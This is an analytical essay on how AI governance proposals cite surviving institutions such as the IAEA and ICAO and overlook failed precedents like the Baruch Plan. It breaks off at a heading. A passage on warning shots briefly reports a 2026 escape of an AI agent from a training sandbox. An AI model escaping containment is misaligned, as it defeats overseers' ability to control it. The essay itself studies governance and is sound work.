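# The selection of success stories in historical analogies for AI governance institutions

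## How arguments from historical precedent work

People who want new institutions to govern artificial intelligence often point to an agency, treaty or set of rules that dealt with an earlier danger, and propose something similar for AI. A precedent is a past institution, treaty or reform cited in this way, as a model or a lesson. Many of the precedents cited come from nuclear arms control and aviation safety, which both have a reputation for having worked. Such success may be typical once a danger becomes known. But people may remember these cases because of their reputation and forget others, which would make the argument much weaker.

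### An agency like the IAEA

A well-known example is *Governance of superintelligence*, a short post that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published on 22 May 2023. By superintelligence they meant future systems far more capable than even artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of work. They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is the United Nations' nuclear agency, and its inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

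The AI version would have authority over any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, limit how widely developers deploy a system, and set how securely they must hold it. Altman and his colleagues thought that tracking computing power and energy use might make this workable. Companies could first adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could follow. Projects below the threshold would face no licences or audits of this kind.

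The three wrote very little about nuclear history beyond calling nuclear energy a commonly used example of a technology with which "we can't just be reactive". They did not describe how the IAEA came about or how well it has done its job. In testimony to the US Senate the same month, Altman named the successful creation of the IAEA as a precedent for regulating technology, according to the historian Röhrlich's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. Japan Today's *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation* (2026) reports that he repeated the proposal at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. By July he had added global aviation safety rules and international financial standards to his list of models. He reasons that rival powers have found ways to govern dangerous technologies together, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set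 global AI standards* (2026).

Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Nuclear technology posed a grave danger.
2. Governments built an institution to deal with it.
3. The institution worked.
4. Advanced AI resembles nuclear technology in the respects that matter.
5. Therefore a similar institution would work for AI.

This is an ordinary argument from analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the standard form, in which a source case S resembles a target case T in certain known respects, S has a further feature Q, and so T also has Q or something close to it. Here S is nuclear technology, T is advanced AI, and Q is that an international agency brought the danger under control. The conclusion does not follow with certainty, and nobody has found an acceptable general rule for when such an inference is sound.

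Aristotle analysed the argument from example, a close relative of the argument from historical precedent. In his illustration, a speaker wants to persuade the Athenians that war with Thebes would be an evil. The speaker recalls that Thebes's war against its neighbours, the Phocians, was an evil to Thebes, and infers that fighting one's neighbours is an evil. Since Athens and Thebes are neighbours, he concludes that war between them would be an evil too. The speaker thus infers a general rule from a single case and applies it to a new one. Aristotle noted that this kind of argument does not draw its proof from all the particular cases.

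The IAEA argument has the same structure. It generalises from nuclear technology to a rule such as "governments can control a dangerous technology with an inspection agency", then applies that rule to AI. Critics who doubt that AI resembles nuclear technology are questioning whether the rule applies to AI. Those who doubt the choice of example are questioning the rule itself, since a speaker who remembered a profitable war against a neighbour would have reached the opposite rule about such wars.

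How much the choice of precedents matters depends on what the speaker wants to conclude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes analogies that aim to show that an idea deserves serious attention from analogies that aim to show that it is probable. For the first aim, one working agency is enough, because it proves that states sometimes accept inspectors, however many other agencies have failed. OpenAI's post can be read as having this aim. But the claim that an IAEA for AI would *probably* work, or that a disaster would probably bring one about, depends on how often such things happen, so failures count as much as successes.

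### What the critics attack

Most published criticism targets the fourth premise, similarity. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain, and she writes that critics usually point to differences between the two. AI has uses across the whole economy, while a nuclear weapon has one. Software is also hard to detect, private companies lead AI development, people disagree about the risks, and the technology changes fast.

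Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, made the case from difference within weeks of OpenAI's post. So did Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, a direct reply to OpenAI. Stewart rejects the model for AI even though he grants at least much of the third premise, accepting that the IAEA's safeguards give confidence that states are not diverting the material under inspection.

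AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) expands on the objection with three differences between AI and nuclear technology. First, AI has a wider range of uses. Second, nuclear technology depends on plutonium or enriched uranium, which a group of suppliers can withhold, whereas AI has no equivalent input. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly moved them in large numbers, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. Third, even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's strategic position, so what matters is whether the country has one, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

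Some of these objections have better answers than others. On chips, Hatz reports Mauricio Baker's argument that verification may be manageable for AI if inspectors concentrate on hardware. Verification means checking, through inspection, measurement or records, that the parties to an agreement are keeping it. Hatz also argues that the critics overlook much of the comparison's purpose. Nuclear history gives researchers concepts such as deterrence and examples of failed approaches to avoid, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. None of this requires AI to be much like a nuclear bomb.

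Yet the dispute over similarity barely addresses how the examples are chosen. AI Frontiers' commentary ends by recommending better models: the US Food and Drug Administration, the International Telecommunication Union, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency through which governments agree common standards for civil flight. All of them are still in operation. Ho (2023), in *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, likewise names ICAO, the IAEA and the particle physics laboratory CERN as the usual analogies, then warns that AI will be unlike aviation, particle physics or nuclear technology. A reader who accepts the criticism and replaces the IAEA with ICAO is still relying on an institution that survived.

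The premise that the institution worked receives less scrutiny. An essay from the think tank CIRSD simply credits American policy with decades of "widely effective" global governance of nuclear technology, and finds the parallels with AI evident. The academic literature is more careful. Several works in Hatz's review point to the IAEA's trouble with enforcement, and others study failed nuclear proposals. These failures seldom appear in the short lists of models that chief executives and ministers cite.

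### From crisis to effect

A list of working institutions includes only cases that reached the end of a process. This process, called the reform sequence, has six stages: crisis, formal proposal, adoption, operation, survival and effect. A case can drop out at any stage. The nuclear case illustrates most of the stages because it went through the early ones twice.

A crisis, which policy scholars call a focusing event, is a disaster, attack or near-miss that draws public attention to a danger. For nuclear weapons, the obvious candidate is the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945.

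Speeches and company blog posts come before a formal proposal, in which someone puts a plan to a body that could adopt it. In November 2026, for instance, Altman and Brockman called on AI companies to agree on shared limits to how far AI may surpass people. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should sit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The nuclear counterpart reached the formal stage after the Second World War, when the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, nations would have handed all dangerous nuclear activities to an international organisation with a monopoly over them.

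The Baruch Plan failed at the adoption stage, when the Soviet Union rejected it. One explanation that Hatz cites is that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance. The plan is therefore an example of a stillborn institution, meaning a body or treaty that governments formally proposed or signed but that never came into operation. A signed treaty can be stillborn if it never receives the ratifications it needs, and so can an agency that exists in law but has no staff or money.

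The second attempt produced a working agency. President Eisenhower proposed it to the UN General Assembly in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, and the IAEA opened in 1957.

A lasting reform is a rule or institution that governments adopt after a crisis and that still operates with its main powers after a stated period. This report uses ten years, by convention, unless a source uses another period. The definition requires the main powers to remain so that it excludes cases such as an inspectorate that keeps its offices but loses its right of entry.

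Effect is the last stage and the hardest to establish. A reform has an effect if the danger is smaller than it would have been without the reform, and nobody can observe how the same decades would have gone without the IAEA. In one of the works that Hatz reviews, the philosopher Toby Ord points out that nuclear history offers no direct counterfactuals.

### Three questions in one

Arguments from precedent tend to merge three separate questions: how often crises lead to reform, how often reforms last, and how often lasting reforms reduce the danger. In the Senate, Altman cited what Röhrlich paraphrases as the "successful creation" of the IAEA. This is evidence about whether governments can set up such a body, but not about whether the body made anyone safer. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, writes that the moment for legislation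 has come and may pass, and he asks for "durable safeguards". Good timing helps get a law adopted, but the law's durability depends on what happens in the years afterwards.

Put as probabilities, the three questions multiply:

P(lasting reform that reduces the danger | crisis) = P(reform | crisis) × P(reform lasts | reform) × P(danger falls | lasting reform)

Suppose, for illustration, that each factor on the right is one half. Of 100 crises, 50 lead to a reform that comes into operation, 25 of those reforms last, and 12 or 13 of them reduce the danger. Although each step succeeds half the time, about seven crises in eight end without a lasting reform that helped. Someone who studied only the dozen successes would find that every one began with a crisis, but would learn nothing about the other 88 crises. Social scientists call this selection on the outcome, which means choosing cases because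 they ended in success (or in failure) and then inferring causes from them.

This formula gives no credit to a reform that governments repeal after five years, even though it may still have saved lives in that time. A high value for one factor may also go with a low value for another. Röhrlich observes that the nuclear nonproliferation regime grew out of the instruments that states were willing to accept rather than the most foolproof ones available. A rule weak enough for everyone to sign may pass easily and last for decades because it constrains nobody very much. A high rate of adoption or survival is therefore not by itself evidence of a large effect.

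### Disaster and anticipation

Some precedents involve no crisis. The International Telegraph Union was founded in Paris in 1865 because a new technology required agreements across borders, and Röhrlich places it at the start of a long line of such efforts. Cases like this are evidence about whether governments can agree on rules before serious harm occurs, but not about what they do after a disaster.

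Some hopes for AI governance rest on a warning shot, an AI incident serious enough to show the danger but limited enough to leave time for a response. The 2026 escape of an AI agent from a training sandbox, after which OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models, may or may not qualify. Relying on a warning shot means predicting that harm will produce reform, and only precedents that began with harm can support that prediction.

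The IAEA is hard to classify as either a precaution or a response to harm. OpenAI's leaders cited nuclear energy as a reason to act in advance. But AI Frontiers' commentary traces the nuclear regime to a global consensus that arose from the bomb's use, and several scholars in Hatz's review contrast the present disagreement about AI with a unified response to Hiroshima. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA* says the agency arose from "deep fears and expectations", which is consistent with both accounts.

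Röhrlich, who has written a history of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thinks it is too simple to say that a shocked world decided to stop the bomb. Several leading figures of the early nuclear age thought they could not prevent its spread. Eisenhower wanted to share civilian technology and limit proliferation, but he also wanted to make nuclear development legitimate, turn public attention from military to peaceful uses of nuclear technology, and shape the new world order.

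Zaidi and Dafoe, whose work Hatz discusses, argue that between 1944 and 1951 the atomic bomb's spectacular impact and the sense of international crisis led people to seriously consider proposals that would normally have looked naive. This is evidence that a disaster can help an idea become a formal proposal. But the International Atomic Energy Agency, which people now cite as a precedent, opened twelve years after Hiroshima, under a different plan and for different reasons, so it is weak evidence that a disaster can turn a proposal into an institution.

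The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspection, fits the pattern of disaster and response even less well. Hatz summarises an account by Boudreaux and colleagues in which the treaty became possible only when the United States and the Soviet Union were each vulnerable to the other and both saw an advantage in keeping the weapons from spreading. If that account is right, the treaty came from a change in the two governments' interests. Its success, however great, gives little help in guessing whether an AI accident would produce such a change.

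## Which precedents AI governance proposals cite

One way to test whether proposals favour successes is to list the precedents they cite and count the failures. The fullest list is in *International AI Institutions* (2023) by Maas and Villalobos, a literature review for the Institute for Law & AI. The review concentrates on proposals for a new international AI body, which often cite an older body as an example. It sorts these bodies by function into seven models and reports 35 commonly cited examples, 24 rarely explored ones and 49 proposals for new AI institutions.

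### Counting the failures

The table below lists the common examples by model. An example "never operated" if nobody set up the body or carried out the plan. All others count as having operated, even if they worked badly or have since collapsed. An institution that appears under several models counts once in the total, as does a group of similar treaties. The table leaves out soft law, meaning declarations, codes of conduct and certification schemes without legal force.

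| Model | Common examples | Never operated |
|---|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC); its biodiversity counterpart, IPBES; Scientific Assessment Panel of the UN Environment Programme | None |
| Building political consensus and norms | Conferences of the parties to treaties; OECD; G20; G7; the internet names body ICANN; Outer Space Treaty; World Summits on the Information Society | None |
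| Coordinating policy and regulation | World Trade Organization; ICAO; International Maritime Organization; IAEA; Financial Action Task Force; UN Environment Programme; Law of the Sea institutions; the UN's food safety unit and warning system | None |
| Enforcing standards or restrictions | IAEA; NPT; nuclear-weapon-free zones; bilateral nuclear arms treaties; Preparatory Commission for the nuclear test-ban treaty; Nuclear Suppliers Group; Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls; Missile Technology Control Regime; Open Skies Treaty; Atomic Development Authority; plans to regulate military aviation | Atomic Development Authority; military aviation plans |
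| Stabilisation and emergency response | Financial Stability Board; UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction; Interpol | None |
| Joint research | CERN; the fusion project ITER; International Space Station; Human Genome Project; Atomic Development Authority | Atomic Development Authority |
| Sharing benefits and access | Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance; Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria; the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | None |

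That makes 37 different examples, close to the review's own count of 35, which presumably groups some of them differently. Two of the 37 never operated. One is the Atomic Development Authority, which would have held the nuclear monopoly under the Baruch Plan. The other is a set of early and mid-twentieth-century plans to regulate military aviation worldwide. Maas and Villalobos acknowledge this but include them because people still discuss them as inspirations for AI. The summary table in an earlier edition of the review lists the Atomic Development Authority twice and omits the aviation plans.

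A few cases are doubtful. The Preparatory Commission for the test-ban treaty counts as operating because it runs a working network of monitoring stations, but the treaty has never entered into force. ITER has staff, money and a building site, but its reactor has yet to run. Recoding both as failures would raise the total from two to four of the 37 cases, or from about 5% to 11%. The Open Skies Treaty counts as operating because its members flew observation aircraft over one another's territory for years, but the United States and Russia have both left it. Counting the aviation plans separately would also add failures.

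A low share of failures does not prove bias by itself. Two failures in 37 would be a fair sample if about 19 in 20 proposed international bodies came into operation, but nobody in this literature claims that rate. The 49 AI proposals suggest a much lower one. A 2018 French and Canadian plan for a panel like the IPCC became the Global Partnership on AI, but most of the others have not been implemented. This evidence is weak because many of the 49 come from academic papers and never went before a body that could adopt them.

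The rarely explored examples lean even further towards working institutions. All of them have operated, as expected of examples that Maas and Villalobos chose for showing promise. They include the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors enforce the ban on those weapons; the World Meteorological Organization; and the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards. Selecting for promise is a sensible way to find a design to copy, but it means the list can't be used to estimate how often such designs succeed.

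A few proposals take a failure as their model. Daniel Dewey suggested a joint international project with a monopoly over hazardous AI development, in the spirit of the Baruch Plan, but conceded that the idea might be politically intractable. Far more proposals are modelled on the IAEA, and the review describes these as a significant part of the literature on international AI governance.

### Operating and working

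The count covers the reform sequence only up to operation, so it cannot show whether the 35 examples that operated reduced any danger. The review does not settle that either. Maas and Villalobos write that they outlined the models "without always making an assessment of their weaknesses or their effectiveness". They call for research on this question, which they think could be critical for finding models that would reduce AI risks in practice as well as on paper.

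They also point to existing scholarship that such research could use. Some of it documents treaties that failed to achieve their stated purposes, states that kept to the letter of an obligation while evading its purpose, and governments that left or replaced an institution when it stopped suiting them. More favourable studies find, for example, that international norms have changed how states think about wars over territory, and that even non-binding norms can influence behaviour. An author who cites the World Trade Organization or the IPCC as a model could therefore check how well it has worked, but can also cite it without doing so.

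In 2023, the United Nations' High-Level Advisory Body on AI published an interim report that looked at existing institutions, including those for nuclear weapons and finance, for examples of global cooperation. Two civil society groups, Global Partners Digital and ECNL (2024), objected that the report did not evaluate how effective those institutions were or how well such models would protect human rights. They set out to fill this research gap.

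Even a careful record of past performance might mislead, because the conditions for founding institutions have changed. Maas and Villalobos warn that proposals based on organisations set up decades ago may underestimate this change. States now tend to extend existing rules or bodies to cover new problems, and American policy has shifted from treaties towards non-binding agreements. If they are right, the creation of the IAEA in 1957 is weaker evidence about what governments would do today than it would have been in 1970.

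Citing only the finished institution also leaves out how long it took to build. The review cites Roberts's point that almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessments came before the IPCC. Someone who proposes an "IPCC for AI" may picture the panel as it works today and overlook the groundwork, which AI mostly lacks.

OpenAI's call for an IAEA for superintelligence won support from the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and others then proposed bodies like the IPCC and ICAO (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). The search for a single institutional solution faded within a year, according to the same account, because the problems that AI raises and the parties involved are too varied. But a proposal that combines features of the IAEA, the IPCC and ICAO still draws only on institutions that survived.

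### How the nuclear literature differs

The charge holds less well for academic work on nuclear history. Hatz reviewed 43 works, which she found by searching two scholarly databases, the preprint server arXiv and the wider web for articles, preprints and reports in English. Her search terms paired "artificial intelligence" with phrases such as "arms control", "nonproliferation" and "atoms for peace", and she also checked the reference lists of the works she selected. She included works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded works that barely engaged with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations about AI, or argued only for extending existing law to particular uses of AI.

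She sorted the works into four problem areas, and the way authors choose their cases varies a good deal between them.

Studies of early nuclear development, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first attempts at international control, focus on failure. Grace examined the physicist Leó Szilárd's campaign to keep fission research secret and judged its success limited or ambiguous at best. Ord studied the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the bomb, and found that Soviet spies had undermined its security. He concluded that AI developers should not put off safety work until just before they build very powerful systems, because key ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind. These studies also treat the Baruch Plan mainly as a warning. They do not favour successes, and a critic could more easily accuse them of favouring failures. A few failures from the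 1940s do not show that international control usually fails.

**International security and strategy.** Some works in this group compare successes with failures, while others adapt a policy that went ahead. Ding compared occasions when the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China to occasions when such cooperation failed. He found that complex technologies require a high degree of trust because each side risks exposing sensitive information. Boudreaux and colleagues likewise compared the failed Baruch Plan with the relatively successful NPT. Including both outcomes at least makes it possible to examine what differed between them. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", by contrast, takes Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" as its model. It would offer countries a share of AI's benefits while restricting chips for those that stay outside the arrangement.

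Authors who cite international institutions and agreements usually start from ones that came into operation, above all the IAEA. Hatz reports that most of these authors also stress the IAEA model's limitations, and Baker's study of arms control verification covers failures as well as successes. The charge of selecting success stories therefore applies to their choice of institutions, but much less to how they describe them.

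**Domestic safety regulation.** The charge of selecting success stories fits this group best. The group is fairly new, and Hatz suggests that the EU's AI Act and the founding of national AI safety institutes may have created demand for it. Its papers study regulators such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), along with rules for medicines and finance. They recommend, among other things, that AI developers be required to demonstrate that certain risks stay below set thresholds, and that a single outside body oversee audits or the response to incidents. Hatz calls the group "quite optimistic" because it suggests that AI regulation can build on "proven frameworks".

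That optimism comes partly from choosing working regulators as precedents. They are the right cases for learning how to divide audits between public inspectors and private firms, because a regulator that never opened has no auditing practice to study. But studying them doesn't reveal how many similar agencies legislators rejected, underfunded or abolished. Advice about how to run an agency can therefore be sound even when the expectation of getting one is too optimistic.

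Hatz also writes that early studies often concentrated on the 1940s, when attempts at control were uncertain and mostly unsuccessful, while more recent work frequently draws on later institutions and agreements, such as the IAEA, the NPT and arms control treaties. She thinks the focus changed because AI has developed rapidly, and researchers now study it as a technology that governments must regulate rather than one that might emerge. As a result, the nuclear cases have shifted towards institutions that survived, just as policymakers have begun to want practical advice.

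### Which uses survive a biased choice

Hatz defends the nuclear analogy on the grounds that it supplies concepts, warnings and bolder options as well as templates to copy. This defence also helps with the choice of cases, because a biased sample harms some of these uses more than others.

A concept borrowed from a precedent can be useful even if the precedent was chosen because it succeeded. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that neither side will start a nuclear war because both would be destroyed, into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states could attack one another's AI infrastructure. This threat might deter any of them from trying to reach superintelligence alone. Readers can understand the idea and argue about whether it applies to AI without knowing how anyone chose the example. But a prediction that the arrangement would keep the peace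 relies on the Cold War, a single case that people remember as a success for deterrence because no nuclear war broke out.

Precedents can still support warnings, though weaker ones. Ord's single case is enough to show that secrets can leak even from a wartime weapons programme, but not how often they do. The Baruch Plan is harder to draw a warning from because, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, support for it eroded for several reasons at once, including Cold War tension, excessive secrecy and domestic political manoeuvring. A future plan for AI might share only some of these problems. Warnings also require a sample that includes failures. An author who reads only about successful agencies will mostly learn which parts of them would not transfer to AI.

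Historical precedents can widen the range of options even if they failed. Emery-Xu and colleagues revive the idea of international control from the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, the American study behind the Baruch Plan, while acknowledging that it would require states to give up much of their sovereignty and has no modern precedent. Because serious people once considered such a plan, a similar one for AI is worth discussing whatever happened to the original, but this history is not evidence of how likely governments are to agree to one now.

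The use that suffers most is the template, because a list of survivors gives no idea of how often the copied design succeeds.

### Precedents in 2025 and 2026

Public statements are shorter than academic papers and leave less room to discuss failed precedents. By July 2026, Altman's models were the IAEA, aviation safety rules and financial standards, all of them working arrangements. When he addressed the UN Security Council in September, he said that rival countries had at times come together "in the face of a powerful new technology". The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) does not report him naming any of these occasions. An appeal to unnamed successes is hard to check because listeners will supply their own examples, probably famous ones. At the same meeting, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's new scientific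 panel on AI, called the threat unprecedented.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers a domestic precedent. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, takes the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as its model because aircraft must pass technical inspections before they go into service. Under his proposal, qualified third parties would have to test AI models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and a government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei argues that transparency laws are no longer enough, citing the effect on cybersecurity of Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview.

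At the Security Council he asked for more international measures, including common testing standards, a system for reporting serious incidents, and an agreement against using AI to develop biological weapons. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) mentions no precedent for these measures.

Microsoft's 2024 book *Global Governance* has chapters on ICAO, CERN, the IAEA, the IPCC and a group of financial bodies. According to its foreword, conversations about AI policy had filled with the acronyms of international institutions that "today govern" other fields. That description excludes any institution that never opened or has since closed.

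Governments were divided over whether to follow such models. Hürriyet Daily News reports that the United States opposed a global regulatory body at the September meeting, while China's ambassador called for stronger regulatory frameworks and emergency response mechanisms. The Korea Times quotes Donald Trump as saying that AI will surpass the Industrial Revolution. He used the comparison to argue against stifling growth, so it was a precedent for AI's benefits rather than its governance.

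*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written for a government, does cite failures. It draws on the history of tobacco, oil and the internet, describes how tobacco and oil companies misrepresented critical data during important periods for policy, and argues for early action and public transparency. It adds that AI companies need not share those industries' motives or follow the same path, and that well-designed rules can bring large benefits. The failures it cites are mainly failures to regulate in time. They support having rules for AI but do not show how likely legislators are to pass them.

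GW Regulatory Studies Center's commentary *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* cites human gene editing. Scientists had broadly agreed not to make heritable changes to human DNA yet, but no binding rule enforced the agreement. China criminalised the practice, and the World Health Organization started work on guidelines, only after someone had made such changes anyway. The case counts against voluntary restraint, but it can also be read as a success for reform after a crisis.

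Researchers have begun to collect failures more systematically. *GPS-Bench* (2026) tests how well language models analyse AI governance problems and argues that recent failures often resemble older ones in areas such as public health, finance and export controls. When the researchers gave a system historical examples from outside AI, its accuracy at identifying how governance had failed rose from 75% to 83%. This supports the claim that the same kinds of failure recur, but it cannot show how often governance fails, because every case in such an exercise is a failure.

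Campaigners who want a halt to dangerous AI development rely on precedents that operated. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, one of whom works with the campaign group PauseAI, propose a "pause button" that would restrict access to the computing power needed for large training runs. They discuss four precedents at length:

- the NPT and the IAEA
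- the Chemical Weapons Convention and the OPCW
- the Wassenaar Arrangement
- Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into use

Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that the nuclear regime has struggled to enforce its rules against states such as North Korea, and that the chemical weapons regime has trouble with powerful or uncooperative governments. Still, they recommend the nuclear regime as apparently "the most successful model we have". They are openly selecting on the outcome, which is reasonable for people who want to copy inspection methods. They also say they do not assume the political will for a pause exists, so their precedents are more relevant to how a pause might work than to whether governments would agree to one.

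One of their lesser examples, the US Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, did fail. They cite the law, which paid farmers to produce less, as a parallel for limiting the production of AI chips. The Supreme Court struck it down in 1936, and Congress replaced it two years later. The law is still a fair illustration of the mechanism, but it is evidence against the idea that production limits survive legal challenge.

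In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), a Brazilian government adviser, proposes international oversight of the hardware that runs AI models. His main precedent is the IAEA, and he also cites ICAO standards and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. But he includes a recent failure as well, the US AI Diffusion Rule, which set conditions for exporting advanced chips. The US government issued the rule in January 2025 and withdrew it that May. Gomes reads the episode as a sign that officials were willing to make access to chips depend on verifiable compliance, but it is equally a sign that such willingness may not last.

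Recent proposals do cite failed precedents, but mostly to show that rules are needed or that an idea is conceivable. They support the institution they want by citing ones that were actually established. The main exception is academic studies of the Baruch Plan, which treat the failure of one proposed institution as evidence about the prospects for another.

None of these authors explicitly accuses AI governance proposals of survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions from survivors alone, though several come close. Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe worry about reasoning from a single case and about biases in the historical record, and Röhrlich asks historians to scrutinise simple analogies. Critics do make the charge explicitly in a related debate, against the argument that AI will be safe because earlier technologies turned out to be safe. They reply that the comparison works only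 for a technology already known to be safe, which is what the argument is meant to prove.

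## How comparative studies choose their cases

Comparing several precedents can correct for the fame of any one of them, but only if the comparison includes failures and the researcher did not choose the cases based on their outcomes. Five studies written with AI in mind compare precedents at some length.

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of trade, environmental and other international regimes to ask whether AI needs one central body or can be governed by many overlapping ones. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), some of them researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, sketched four possible bodies for AI and matched each with older institutions.

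Two works examine each case in more depth. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) covers five international security agreements on technologies with both civilian and military uses. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), written for the think tank RAND, compares the governance of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, Loke's summer project at the Center on Long-Term Risk, looks at scientists and companies that tried to limit a danger themselves.

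| Study | Cases | Rule for choosing them | Failures included? | How the authors judged success | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cihon and colleagues | Episodes from trade, environment, internet, health, labour and arms control | None stated; relevance to six considerations | Yes, many | Case by case, from earlier scholarship | The value of a central body depends on its design; for now, monitor the fragmented system |
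| Ho and colleagues | 12 main precedents for four proposed bodies | Relevance: similar functions | One body that never opened; a mention of failed talks on verification | No common measure | All four bodies could be useful, but each may prove unworkable |
| Wasil and colleagues | IAEA, START treaties, OPCW, Wassenaar Arrangement, Biological Weapons Convention | Relevance: security agreements on dual-use technologies | Yes: weak agreements, and a case of non-compliance for each | No common measure; attention to violations and the response | Verification is essential; enforcement is hard |
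| Vermeer | Nuclear technology, internet, encryption, genetic engineering | Fame and variety: influential people already propose these models, and they differ | Yes: encryption, gene-edited babies | Broad verdicts on outcomes | The right model depends on AI's risks, its cost and whether it has physical inputs to control |
| Loke | Six efforts at self-governance | Relevance: ratings of 20 leads, plus intuition | Yes | Loke's own judgement | Efforts are likelier when the risk is salient, among other factors |

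None of these authors sampled from a complete list of cases of a stated kind. They all chose cases for their relevance to AI, and Vermeer also considered how famous they were. Loke came closest to sampling by rating a longer list on fixed criteria, but that list was a collection of possible cases and was incomplete.

### Relevance, fame and variety

Vermeer is the most open about how he chose his cases. He took technologies whose governance influential people already want to copy for AI, and he wanted them to differ from one another to offer a wider range of lessons. This suits a report for policymakers, who will hear these comparisons anyway and need to know where they fail. But if advocates prefer admired models, choosing cases from their proposals will favour those models too.

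Vermeer's demand for variety counteracts that. In his introduction, he names people outside government who want an agency like the IAEA, a commitment to openness or a moratorium like those in genetic engineering, but nobody who holds up encryption policy as a model. Encryption is also the case he calls a cautionary tale.

Wasil and colleagues choose five international agreements on dual-use technologies, a category they argue is especially relevant because AI is also dual-use. They do not list the other agreements in the category or explain why they chose these five. Several measures in Vermeer's short history of nuclear governance seem to qualify too, including the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the Missile Technology Control Regime of 1987 and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. If the researchers had started with a full list, they would have had to include the 1996 treaty,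 which has never entered into force, or explain why they left it out.

Ho and colleagues began with the jobs that an international body might do for AI, such as setting safety standards or monitoring compliance. They grouped these jobs into four models, then looked for organisations with similar functions. The Carnegie Endowment similarly sorted proposals into four broad functions in 2024. This method turns up few failures, because an organisation that never opened performs no functions. Among the twelve main precedents, only the Atomic Development Authority never opened. Ho and colleagues mention it as a possible inspiration for a body that would hold powerful AI. All twelve also appear among the common examples in the Institute for Law & AI's literature review, so the two lists are hardly independent support for any of them.

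This does little harm where Ho and colleagues only want to show that something is possible. For example, they note that states bar flights from jurisdictions without ICAO certification, and suggest that states could similarly restrict AI imports from countries that a new organisation had not certified.

Cihon and colleagues state no rule for choosing cases. They discuss six considerations, such as political power and the risk of slowness, and illustrate each with episodes that fit. They give examples both for and against a central body. In favour of one, they credit the World Trade Organization (WTO) with rules so strong that environmental negotiators avoid trade measures for fear of conflicting with them. Environmental governance, which has no such centre, has produced contradictions. For instance, the Montreal Protocol encouraged hydrofluorocarbons as a replacement for ozone-depleting chemicals,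 although they are potent greenhouse gases.

One argument against a central body is that many states take a long time to agree. In 1947, 19 countries negotiated a 26% cut in tariffs in eight months. The round that began in 1986 took 91 months to reach a 38% cut among 125 parties.

Such examples cannot show that central bodies are usually stronger or slower, because Cihon and colleagues could have picked other episodes. They also offer a rival explanation for their main success. The WTO, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank had the express support of the United States, and may simply have given American power an institutional form. The strength of trade rules would then be due more to American backing than to centralisation. To separate the two, a researcher would need to study central bodies without American backing and decentralised arrangements with strong American backing.

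Even a long list may contain fewer separate cases than it seems to. Cihon and colleagues trace the targets and timetables of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change to the Montreal Protocol, whose negotiators had drawn on an earlier convention on air pollution. Wasil and colleagues report that the OPCW's founders modelled it on the IAEA. When one institution copies another, their shared success or failure is closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

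### Judging success and failure

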